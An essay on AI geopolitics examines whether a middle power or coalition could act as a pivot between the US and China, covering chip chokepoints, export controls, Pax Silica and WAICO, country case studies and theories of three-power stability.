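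It isn't clear how much bargaining power a chokepoint brings. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former American and Dutch officials about this. He sees chokepoints emerging as the dominant strategy for countries that want "sovereign AI", but he questions whether controlling one gives leverage. Withholding a part also gives the customer a reason to find another source, as China is trying to do by building its own lithography machines.

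Cutting off a customer also costs money. China accounts for a third to half of world semiconductor demand, according to Natalucci and Rebucci, and American chip designers need the revenue to pay for their next products. Suppliers of chipmaking equipment and memory have much the same problem.

### Europe, Japan and South Korea

The European Union has a rich market of 450 million people, plenty of capital and ASML, but very little AI computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one cluster in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Mistral, a French firm and Europe's leading model developer, increasingly relies on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

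European plans are small beside American spending. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion in public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. The total is about $35 billion, or a twentieth of what the five American companies may spend in 2026 alone. Chatham House similarly compares the EU's earlier €20 billion plan with the $500 billion American project Stargate, and expects Europe to remain dependent on American cloud providers.

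Access to the European market has changed how big American technology companies behave, as Brookings acknowledges. Losing that market would hurt those companies, and Chinese companies would like to gain it. Still, a threat to switch from American to Chinese AI would be hard to believe from governments that worry about Chinese equipment in their power grids and hospitals.

That leaves ASML. The Dutch government licenses its exports, so the EU doesn't control the company the way Washington controls Nvidia. American rules also reach some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, so the Dutch could not let ASML sell EUV machines to China and expect Washington to do nothing. The Netherlands is probably as close to essential as any European state can be, but it has little freedom to use that position.

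Japan supplies the chip industry with wafers, materials and production equipment, and its factories and robots generate data that developers elsewhere would find hard to replicate. Its main new project, Noetra, is building models for robots and industry with investment from 44 companies and organisations. Noetra's planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so an American licensing decision could affect even this national project.

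South Korea has the strongest claim to third place in models. Korean developers produced eight notable models in 2025 and four more in the first half of 2026, though Brookings judges them weaker than the best American and Chinese systems. South Korea's memory chips matter more than its models, because Huawei could make many more AI chips if South Korea sold China all the high-bandwidth memory it wanted. American AI chip production would suffer badly if Korean companies stopped supplying Nvidia, although the American company Micron also makes this memory.

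Japan and South Korea meet the test of weight better than their model counts suggest. But both are treaty allies of the United States and are within range of Chinese and North Korean missiles. Dittmer was willing to count Japan as a player in an earlier triangle despite its security treaty, but a Japanese or South Korean government would help China overtake the country that protects it only if it were desperate.

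### The Gulf, India and Russia

The Gulf states have energy and money that American developers want. The Carnegie Endowment describes the American lead in data centres as fragile, because limited grid capacity, permits and local opposition are slowing construction in the United States. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects planned outside the United States, China and Europe, compared with the 21 gigawatts it expects Europe to have by 2031.

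These investments mostly strengthen the United States. According to Chatham House, money from the United Arab Emirates lets the United States reinforce its global dominance. Gulf data centres that run on Nvidia chips also depend on continued American permission, so a state that has paid for them has more to lose by displeasing Washington.

The Iran war gave some indication of how essential the Gulf is. In April 2026 Epoch AI's Josh You judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow the expansion of data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but would probably not derail the build-out of computing power. This is believable because world capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, so even $50 billion a year from the Gulf would be only 5 per cent of it. Other investors could probably replace much of that, at some cost.

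Segal lists India among the middle AI powers, and it hosted the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Its main assets are its engineers and its enormous market, but Stanford HAI's data show that for most of 2010 to 2025, many more AI researchers and inventors left India than arrived, with a recovery near the end. India also depends on foreign chips and, for the best systems, on foreign models. If it bought only Chinese AI, American companies would lose users and future revenue, which could matter a good deal over ten years but would not stop them from training their next model.

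Russia was one of the three powers in the original triangle, but its claim to be the third power in AI is weak. Sanctions restrict its access to advanced Western chips, and it controls no major stage of AI chip production. It can sell China energy, and its nuclear weapons make it essential to other parts of the rivalry. But neither side would gain much if Russia's AI developers switched sides.

### A coalition of middle powers

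European, Japanese and South Korean companies together supply lithography systems, optics, measuring equipment, wafers, materials and memory. Without them, American chipmaking would be in serious trouble and China's would be even further behind. A coalition of their governments could pass the test of weight, though none of them passes it comfortably alone.

Brookings proposes a less confrontational approach called "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers would pool training runs, data centres and public purchasing where scale helps, and concentrate on AI for industry, transport, health and other critical systems. They would keep using American technology and could adapt Chinese models that are free to download. The aim is to preserve choice, and Brookings advises against using the chip suppliers' positions to apply pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation the coalition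 wants to avoid.

Brookings estimates that even this would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds can provide tens of billions. If the coalition raised $300 billion over five years, it would spend $60 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the five American companies are expected to spend in 2026. That might be enough to give its members some protection, but not to put them among the leaders.

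GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* recounts a July 2026 argument by Elbridge Colby, the American under secretary of defense for policy, that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment. As an American official, Colby has an obvious interest in saying this, but the history of European cooperation gives his argument some support. EU members compete over where to put data centres and whose company should lead, and France initially opposed joining Pax Silica, the US-led group for secure AI supply chains, before the EU signed in June 2026.

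Sharing the burden would be harder still. Suppose the coalition wanted to stop an American restriction by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands and Japan would lose most of the sales, South Korea would worry about the American troops stationed there, and countries with no chip industry would enjoy the benefits. Washington could worsen the problem by offering exemptions to members one at a time. Brookings also expects it to consider attaching conditions to chip licences and cloud contracts, imposing tariffs on semiconductors and using its security ties to discourage participation.

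Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* measures strengths at each layer of AI technology and finds places where the size of a collective market may matter more than national self-sufficiency. This is a good argument for joint purchasing. But to be a third power in Dittmer's sense, the coalition would also need to decide jointly which side gets its lithography machines and memory, and no existing body could make that decision.

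### The restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut foreigners off from the best models. On 9 June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June the company received an export control directive. It came from the Commerce Department, according to a US official cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

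The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the reasons but said the company was complying. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and had it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that many less capable models could find the same flaws.

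Accounts of who lost access differ because more people lost it than the order required. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment write in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that the government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign access, which is what the order required. But Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

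The sources also disagree about how the administration restricted OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival. Winter-Levy says in one passage that the administration appeared to "strong-arm" OpenAI into limiting access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, and in another that it barred the model's public release. DW reports only a request to limit the release to vetted partners. A request that OpenAI felt unable to refuse would fit all three descriptions.

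Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Reports of two or three weeks refer to the same period. Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government approved Mythos for a set of American organisations. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access to its other Mythos partners, including foreign ones.

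Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the end of the controls by writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to security commitments. Anthropic's account includes both a technical fix, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and its promises to give the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about misuse. These explanations are compatible, but it is hard to tell which concession mattered most.

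The order applied to allies and rivals alike. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Dutch and South Korean citizens were not exempt, despite their countries' importance to the chip industry. Anthropic and the US government worked out the terms for restoring access between themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

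The episode is weaker evidence about what the United States wants to do to its allies. Officials were reacting to a supposed security flaw, Anthropic's other models stayed available everywhere, and 18 days was too short to cause most countries lasting harm. But it does show that foreign governments depend on a decision they have no vote in.

### When a third power would matter most

Winter-Levy thinks the right strategy for a middle power depends on how fast the best AI improves and on the "frontier premium", meaning how large a gap separates the top models from cheaper ones, including open-source models. Each can be high or low, which gives four combinations, and the world can move from one to another. The two factors are partly linked, since spending heavily on computing power may both speed up progress and widen the gap.

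Fast progress and a large gap lead to "Chokepoint World", in which one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. The American lead in chips persists, partly because of export controls, and Chinese models fall rapidly behind. Washington then has the means and the motive to keep the best systems to itself, and Winter-Levy sees the June restrictions as the beginning of such a regime.

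Of the other three worlds, "Tiered Access" combines slow progress with a large gap, which would give a government time to set up different levels of access for different countries. "Transform or Die" combines fast progress with a small gap. Powerful AI is cheap in this world, and countries have to reorganise quickly to keep up. In "Adopt for Advantage", progress is slow and the gap is small, so countries can gain an advantage simply by adopting AI well.

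Winter-Levy argues that control of a chokepoint is valuable in almost all these worlds, and most valuable where AI poses the largest risks to middle powers. This suggests it would be most valuable in Chokepoint World, where the Netherlands or South Korea could use its position to secure access to models it could not replace.

Securing access is a smaller achievement than changing the balance between the United States and China. In Chokepoint World, the gap between them grows, so by Caplow's test a third power would need more and more strength to close it. If American AI were already speeding up its own development, selling EUV machines to China would probably not close the gap in time, because a chip factory takes years to build. Suppliers would therefore matter most early on, while the American lead still depends on export controls that they help enforce.

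If AI develops slowly and the gap is large, suppliers have more time to use their influence, but China also has time to replace them. If Chinese engineers build EUV machines in five to ten years, the Netherlands will lose much of its importance, even if ASML remains the better company.

In the two worlds with a small gap, American restrictions would achieve less because everyone could use a cheap model that was nearly as good. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This could make them richer and safer, but it would make them essential to the larger rivalry only if their markets were big enough to affect which side's companies prospered. India's or the EU's market might be big enough.

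### Could a company be the third player?

Private companies have the resources that middle powers lack. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Segal notes that Washington invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. He regards the leading AI companies as geopolitical actors in their own right. In his view, they understand the technology better than their regulators do and could cut off a weaker state in a dispute over taxes or content.

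American AI companies have the weight of a third power, but they aren't sovereign. On the evening the June directive arrived, Anthropic announced that it would comply, while saying publicly that the government was wrong. No American AI company could offer its best model to Beijing to get better terms from Washington. Their computing power is already part of the American total, so counting one of them as a third player would mean first subtracting its share from that total.

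A company can still weaken its own side by refusing to cooperate. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk even though its Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran. The dispute was serious, but it was about the terms on which Anthropic would serve the American government, not which country it would serve. Chinese companies have less room for such disputes. Segal writes that their interests don't always match the state's, but that the Communist Party is in command.

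Forethought suggests that AI companies could improve their bargaining position with the US government by building secure data centres in middle powers, which would get guaranteed access to the best models in return. A host government might then protect a company from American pressure, and together they would have more freedom than either has alone. However, the letter that ended the June controls said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for re-exports or for transfers within a foreign country. American officials evidently believed they could require licences for such transfers wherever the data centre was.

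## Whether a third AI power could be the pivot

The argument that a third AI power could be the pivot between the United States and China takes the conditions for a profitable pivot and applies them to a weaker country or coalition. It has five premises:

- The United States and China stay hostile over AI.
- Both want something the third power has.
- The third power can deal with both.
- It can credibly move closer to either.
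- Neither can make it choose.

A single country must meet all five conditions at the same time. South Korea makes memory chips that both sides want, and Kazakhstan has signed agreements with both, but neither country has the other's advantage.

### Trump and Xi talk about AI

A pivot between Washington and Beijing would lose its advantage if the two became friends, so any country hoping to play that role has to watch what they say to each other. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) counts three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, with a fourth expected in Miami in December. The first two produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, among other things, and extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027.

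In September the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, though the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

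The premise of hostility holds for now. These agreements are about accidents and war, and don't settle who gets the chips, the customers and the best models. Washington and Moscow opened a nuclear hotline in 1963, and the Cold War went on for another quarter of a century. Bessent said in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The State Department had already told its diplomats in April to warn other governments about Chinese "distillation", the training of smaller models on the output of American ones (Dawn, *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*, 2026).

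A deal on chips would do more harm to third countries than a deal on military AI. In January 2026, the United States began to consider Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy and that Chinese companies had ordered few. If Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, they would have less reason to rent them in Malaysia, and Malaysia would matter less to them.

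### Pax Silica and its Chinese rival

The United States and China have each set up a group for their AI partners. The American group, Pax Silica, dates from 2025. Its other first signatories were Japan, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom, Israel and Singapore, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*. China's group is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to the Carnegie Endowment, Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, together with a thirteen-point plan for AI governance.

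| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 25 signatories by October 2026, including the EU | 29 founders in July 2026, including Russia and Pakistan |
| Aims | Secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and models, and less reliance on adversaries | Cooperation on AI governance and a smaller technology gap between countries |
| Attractions | Joint projects and shared investment | A voice in setting standards |
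| Terms | A non-binding declaration, but Washington objects to rival memberships | China advertises it as open and inclusive |

A wider group of 35 countries signed a less demanding American statement on "AI opportunity" in June 2026. According to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*, it covers regulation that favours innovation, support for start-ups, research and private investment.

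In ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings gives a plausible explanation for the difference in terms. China needs third countries to build a coalition at all, whereas the United States already has a network of allies. Chan thinks this gives power to "swing countries". It would also make China more tolerant of members that keep ties to the United States, since Beijing would rather have a half-committed member than none.

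### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026, and on 16 July the country became a founding member of WAICO. China evidently didn't hold the American agreement against Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* describes him sitting beside Xi at an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July and speaking second, ahead of the UN secretary-general.

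Kazakhstan wants to depend less on oil, about half of its exports, but it cannot supply AI technology itself. Both its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and it has agreed with Firebird, an American data centre developer, to build a site for 100,000 AI processors at a planned cost of $10 billion. China provides joint research and investment, which local officials put at a record $2.8 billion in 2025. In return, Kazakhstan can offer critical minerals, cheap electricity and a location between China, Russia and Europe.

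These are useful to both great powers, but neither depends on them. Kassenova (2026), in *Kazakhstan*, calls the country a "lightweight" by conventional measures of capability. Like a pivot, it is friendly with both great powers, but it is too weak to change the balance between them by breaking with one.

Washington objected anyway. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement. According to The Jerusalem Post's version of the story, American officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that countries could not hold Pax Silica membership alongside "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether the wording would change.

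By October the State Department was taking a similar position in public, telling the Associated Press that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. This is slightly looser than the draft, which ruled out membership itself. A Kazakh diplomat could argue that sending delegates to meetings in Shanghai is not substantive engagement.

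Kazakhstan seems not to have changed course. Four days after the Reuters story, its academy of sciences agreed to develop an AI research platform with its Chinese counterpart, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). In late October, Kazakhstan was still in both groups, and work on the American-backed data centre site was continuing.

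We can estimate how seriously Kazakh officials take the threat. Staying in WAICO makes sense if the chance of losing the $10 billion project, multiplied by $10 billion, is less than the cost of leaving. If leaving cost a whole year of Chinese investment, the chance would have to exceed 28 per cent to justify leaving, but if it cost only a tenth of that, 3 per cent would be enough. These estimates are rough because investment isn't profit. But leaving WAICO probably wouldn't drive away most Chinese investors, which suggests that Kazakh officials either think the Americans are bluffing or care a lot about not offending Xi.

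The United States has gentler methods than expulsion. Kazakhstan's first supercomputer started late because the country was waiting for an American export licence. Officials in Washington could slow the Firebird project the same way without mentioning WAICO.

Neighbouring Uzbekistan has joined WAICO but not Pax Silica. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, said in August that the country wanted American chips and models because they were the most advanced, and Chinese open models because they were much cheaper. Buying from both sides is sensible, and most countries would probably like to do it, but customers as small as Uzbekistan don't decide which side wins.

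### What the Emirates gave up

The United Arab Emirates chose the American side and gained a great deal by it. Its leading AI company, G42, used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, so American officials feared that technology sold to G42 would reach China. In December 2023 G42's chief executive told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 it had sold its Chinese holdings.

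Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 two months later. In 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Commerce Department approved a first large sale of Nvidia chips to G42. The Emirates attended the first Pax Silica meeting without signing, but joined early in 2026.

Simmel thought that the third party does best before it chooses a side. The Emirates' experience partly supports him, because giving up Chinese ties was what it had to offer, and G42 can hardly sell the same shares again. But the rewards have continued since the choice, because the Gulf's money and electricity are still useful to American companies. In AI, at least, the country looks more like a well-rewarded spouse than a pivot. It still trades heavily with China in other things, and Washington has so far tolerated that.

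### Malaysia, Singapore and rented chips

Data centre companies in Southeast Asia served both sides by buying American chips and renting the computing power to Chinese companies that could not import the best chips themselves. One supplier was Singapore-based Megaspeed International, which used data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

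Since November 2023, American rules had required a licence to export advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the company was outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this in May. But a Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them out.

The Commerce Department moved to close that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out two changes that matter here:

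- Data centres anywhere need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.
- Exporters need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American or has an American parent and meets certain conditions.

An American company can therefore build in Malaysia on easier terms than a Malaysian company can. Singapore faces the same licence requirement even though it was one of the first countries to sign the Pax Silica declaration. Signing evidently does not protect a country from American controls if officials think chips are being diverted through it.

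Malaysian companies also can't switch to Chinese chips on the same scale, because Huawei produces much less computing power than Nvidia. They profited from dealing with both sides, and both sides wanted what they had, but the business lasted only as long as Washington tolerated it.

### Tran's theory of ambiguity

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is more optimistic about countries in the middle. She calls them "technological swing states" because they have substantial technical and political capacity but cannot impose rules on everyone else. She attributes their influence partly to the fact that nobody fully understands how large AI models work.

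She argues, roughly, that outsiders cannot judge a model by examining its workings, so they rely on audits, certificates and incident reports. Even a model's developers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer, and the explanations that software produces afterwards may be no more than plausible stories. Companies and governments also have reasons to keep their models secret. Regulators similarly approve drugs based on trials, without knowing exactly why each drug works. On her account, a country whose audits and certificates others trust can influence the rules even if it builds no leading models.

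Governments have a reason to delay committing because they don't know which technology or set of rules will win, and an early commitment to the wrong one could be expensive to reverse. While a country remains uncommitted, both great powers have to consider that pressing it too hard might push it towards the other.

Tran finds a different strategy in each of her three cases, and South Korea's is delay. South Korea depends on the United States for security, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. When Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese factories. Tran thinks the waivers gave the companies time to reorganise before making irreversible investments.

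Singapore aligns with different partners on different subjects, working with the United States, China and the EU on problems such as cybersecurity and digital trade. It also offers an AI governance framework that companies elsewhere use as a template. India tries to change the focus of the negotiations. As host of the G20 in 2023, it shifted the discussion of AI from precaution and security towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds the same emphasis in later negotiations.

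South Korea's case is the best evidence that a country in the middle can win concessions from a great power, but it has little to do with opaque AI models. Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories and the companies' importance to the supply of memory chips seem enough to explain the waivers. The concession has also shrunk. Tran mentions that the US threatened in 2025 to revoke it, and Introl reports that the two companies now have to apply for a licence every year.

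Her other two cases show influence over rules, which is useful but far from making Washington and Beijing compete for a third country's support. The November export rule covered Singapore despite its reputation for careful governance. The great powers gave up very little by accepting India's language in a G20 declaration.

Tran doesn't offer a full causal theory or assume that the three governments planned these strategies, and she acknowledges leaving out the EU, the Emirates, Indonesia, Brazil and private companies. Her idea may fit a mediator better than a pivot. If Trump and Xi wanted to check that humans were controlling each other's military AI, neither would let the other inspect his country's systems freely, but both might accept inspection by a technically competent third country. That country would gain prestige, and perhaps some influence over the rules, by making the rivalry safer.

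### The best case for a pivot

The best candidate for the pivot is probably a coalition that includes the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because their companies control equipment, materials and memory chips that both great powers need. Both powers already court these countries, or at least their companies. The coalition would need an acceptable alternative to American AI and enough unity to use it.

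Cheap Chinese models might supply the alternative. Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them. Suppose the best American system is worth $100 million a year to a government and a free Chinese model is worth $85 million. The government should pay at most $15 million a year for the American one. If the Chinese model is worth only $60 million, that limit rises to $40 million. The government benefits from having the Chinese model available even if it never uses that model.

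Saif Khan, a former U.S. Commerce Department official, said in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would probably prefer Chinese open models, at least at the margin. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, responded to the interest in home-grown AI by calling it "synchronized mediocrity", which may not persuade people worried about dependence.

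Using Chinese models is a poor substitute for close relations with Beijing, though. China gives the models to everyone, so it doesn't need to compete for a particular country's support or reward a government for using them. Reuters also reports that Beijing is considering restrictions on overseas access to some of its leading models. Countries could keep the versions they had already downloaded, but these would become outdated within a year or two. Countries would also need chips to run the models, and those are mostly American.

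Pooled purchasing would give a coalition more to offer. Brookings points out that public authorities in the EU buy roughly €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Committing 1 per cent of this to AI from coalition members would create a market of €20 billion a year, twice the public money offered for Europe's planned gigafactories. American and Chinese companies would both have reason to want a share of that market, and the coalition could set conditions for entry.

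Its members also wouldn't have to threaten to change sides completely, which nobody would believe. The Dutch government could let ASML service slightly more or slightly fewer machines in China. South Korea could approve or postpone a memory factory there. Small moves like these are believable even from an American ally, and South Korea's waivers suggest that Washington will sometimes make concessions to avoid them.

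### Why the coalition would struggle

American export rules apply to many of the goods the coalition would bargain with, including ASML's machines. The new rule on rented chips extends American control to what foreign data centres do with chips they already own. China can punish third countries too, since it has near-monopolies on some critical minerals and has already used them to retaliate against Trump's tariffs.

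The coalition's members would also be bargaining with the United States, which defends most of them. If Washington cast doubt on the timing of an arms delivery, the governments of South Korea or the Baltic states might question whether cheaper AI was worth it, even without a threat to abandon them. India has more freedom because it is not a treaty ally, but its border dispute with China makes it unlikely to move far towards Beijing.

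Europe would have to act as one, and it rarely does so quickly. Brookings compares two earlier attempts at joint action. Airbus had a company, a balance sheet and launch customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, a project to build a European cloud, had a standards association and little money, and never produced a competitor to the American providers. A large joint AI fund would also be difficult because changes to the EU's long-term budget need the agreement of every member state.

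Washington might treat the coalition as disloyal even if it had nothing to do with China. Brookings points out that the draft State Department letter never mentions China and is worded against "duplicative" initiatives in general. Read broadly, that includes a joint European and Asian project to train models. The wording may be careless, but a government deciding whether to join would have to consider it.

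### Who meets the conditions

The table applies the four premises about the third power to the main candidates. The first premise, that the United States and China stay hostile, is the same for all of them. The judgements are for the end of 2026, and some are close calls.

| Candidate | Has what both want | Deals with both | Can credibly move closer to either | Can refuse to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
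| Kazakhstan | Yes, but neither depends on it | Yes | Partly | So far |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Less in AI since 2023 | Not easily | No, it chose |
| Malaysia | Yes | Less since November 2026 | No | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | In small steps | For a year at a time |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes, except for EUV machines | In small steps | Only partly |
| India | Yes, a huge market | Partly | More easily towards Washington | Mostly |
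| A coalition | Yes | Yes | Untested | Perhaps, if it stayed united |

No country meets all five conditions today. Many countries have something both sides want and deal with both, but far fewer can move closer to either side or refuse to choose. Those with the most freedom to do so, such as Kazakhstan and India, have the least effect on who leads in AI. South Korea comes closest to being a pivot because it has substantial influence and has won real concessions, though it still needs American permission to supply its own factories in China.

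Chinese chips could change this more than any new coalition could. If Huawei could export large numbers of good AI chips, Malaysia could turn down American licence terms and Kazakhstan could finish its data centres without Nvidia. Bessent thinks the Chinese are "probably many years behind". Until they catch up, a country that loses access to American chips cannot buy enough AI chips elsewhere.

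## Whether three-power systems are unstable

A country that managed to become the pivot would still have to worry about how long the position could last. Scholars disagree about whether systems of three powers are stable, partly because they use the word for three different things:

- The alignments persist, so friends stay friends and enemies stay enemies.
- All three powers survive.
- The powers avoid war with one another.

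A three-power system can last for decades without being peaceful, as China's did in the third century. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, dates this period from 214 to 264, when Wei, Wu and Shu were fighting over the Han empire. Wu and Shu, the weaker two, fought each other early on but then stayed allied against Wei for about forty years. All three states survived for half a century, but they were at war almost continuously until Wei conquered Shu.

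### Two against one

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that a system of three would tend to become a system of two, because any two powers could combine against the third and share what they took. Morton Kaplan, whose *System and Process in International Politics* (1957) shaped much of the later debate, thought that a balance of power needed at least five major states. A threatened state has several possible allies in a system of five, but none in a system of three once the other two have combined.

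Motin adds that three powers have three relationships that could lead to war, while two powers have only one. He thinks three powers face the constant tension of a two-power contest without the choice of partners that a larger system offers.

Nuclear weapons may make three-power systems more unstable. Motin suggests that a power might want a bigger arsenal because it fears that a nuclear war with one rival would leave it too few weapons to deter the other. But three powers can't each have as many weapons as the other two combined. If A has as many as B and C together, and B has as many as A and C together, then C must have none.

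Randall Schweller made the historical case in *Deadly Imbalances* (1998), a study of the Second World War. He counts Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States as the three poles from 1936, and argues that Hitler wanted to conquer the Soviet Union before he had to face the United States. The war fits Waltz's argument quite well. Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland in 1939, Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and the Soviet Union and the United States then helped destroy Germany, which left two superpowers.

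Schweller's predictions depend on what each state wants as well as on the number of powers. Motin doubts that there were three poles. He points out that Schweller's own figures for 1940 put France alongside Germany and the Soviet Union as a leading military power, and that the German army had no clear advantage over the French just before the war. This is a good objection to calling the late 1930s tripolar, but it is weaker for the period after France fell.

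Motin also uses an example based on Schweller's book to work out which of the others each power should join. Power A has a strength of 9, B has 6 and C has 3. The table shows the result if two of them defeat the third and divide its strength in proportion to their own.

| Winning pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10.8 | 7.2 | 0 |
| A and C | 13.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| B and C | 0 | 12 | 6 |

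C does best by joining B, which is why Motin expects the two weaker powers to ally against the strongest. But B and C together are only as strong as A, so they could not count on winning. If they did win, C would face a neighbour twice its size with no other power to help it. C therefore has as much reason to avoid helping B destroy A as it has to help B hold A back.

### Wagner's opposite result

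Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, modeled this kind of caution as a formal game and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Waltz. Wagner claimed that there is "a well-defined sense" in which the most stable system has three actors. Later writers remember the article for this finding without the qualification.

In Wagner's model and others like it, as *Balance of Power and System Stability* explains, a system is stable when every state in it can guarantee its own survival. Motin therefore goes too far when he says Wagner argued that three-power systems are inherently peaceful. Wagner did find distributions of power that produce peace as well as survival, but he found at least one in every type of system he examined, not only those with three powers.

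In a simple version of the argument, three states have 100 units of resources each. Any state with more than 150, half the total, can defeat the other two together. Suppose A and B attack C, and C concentrates its defence against B. A then meets no resistance and quickly takes C's resources. As A approaches 150, B must stop it or become the next victim, so B changes sides and joins C, which survives with fewer resources.

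How much C has left depends on how fast an unopposed attacker can absorb resources and how fast the other states can redirect their forces. Wagner suggests the division of Germany after 1945 as a possible real example, since the victors soon quarrelled over what each would get.

Suppose the fighting stops with A holding 150 units of resources, B 100 and C 50. A can't take any more without uniting the other two against it. B and C can't safely fight each other, because A could join in and end up with more than half the total. This may help explain Wagner's finding that the more stable peaceful distributions are unequal.

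Two-power systems lack this protection. Motin reports an argument by Niou, Ordeshook and Rose that when one of two powers weakens, no third power can restore the balance.

In Wagner's model, the attackers A and B stop because neither can trust the other with what they take from C. If they could sign an enforceable agreement to split C evenly, they would eliminate C, and each would finish with 150 and not have to fear the other. Wagner therefore concludes that international systems may be less stable when states are better able to make binding agreements, contrary to much of the writing on cooperation.

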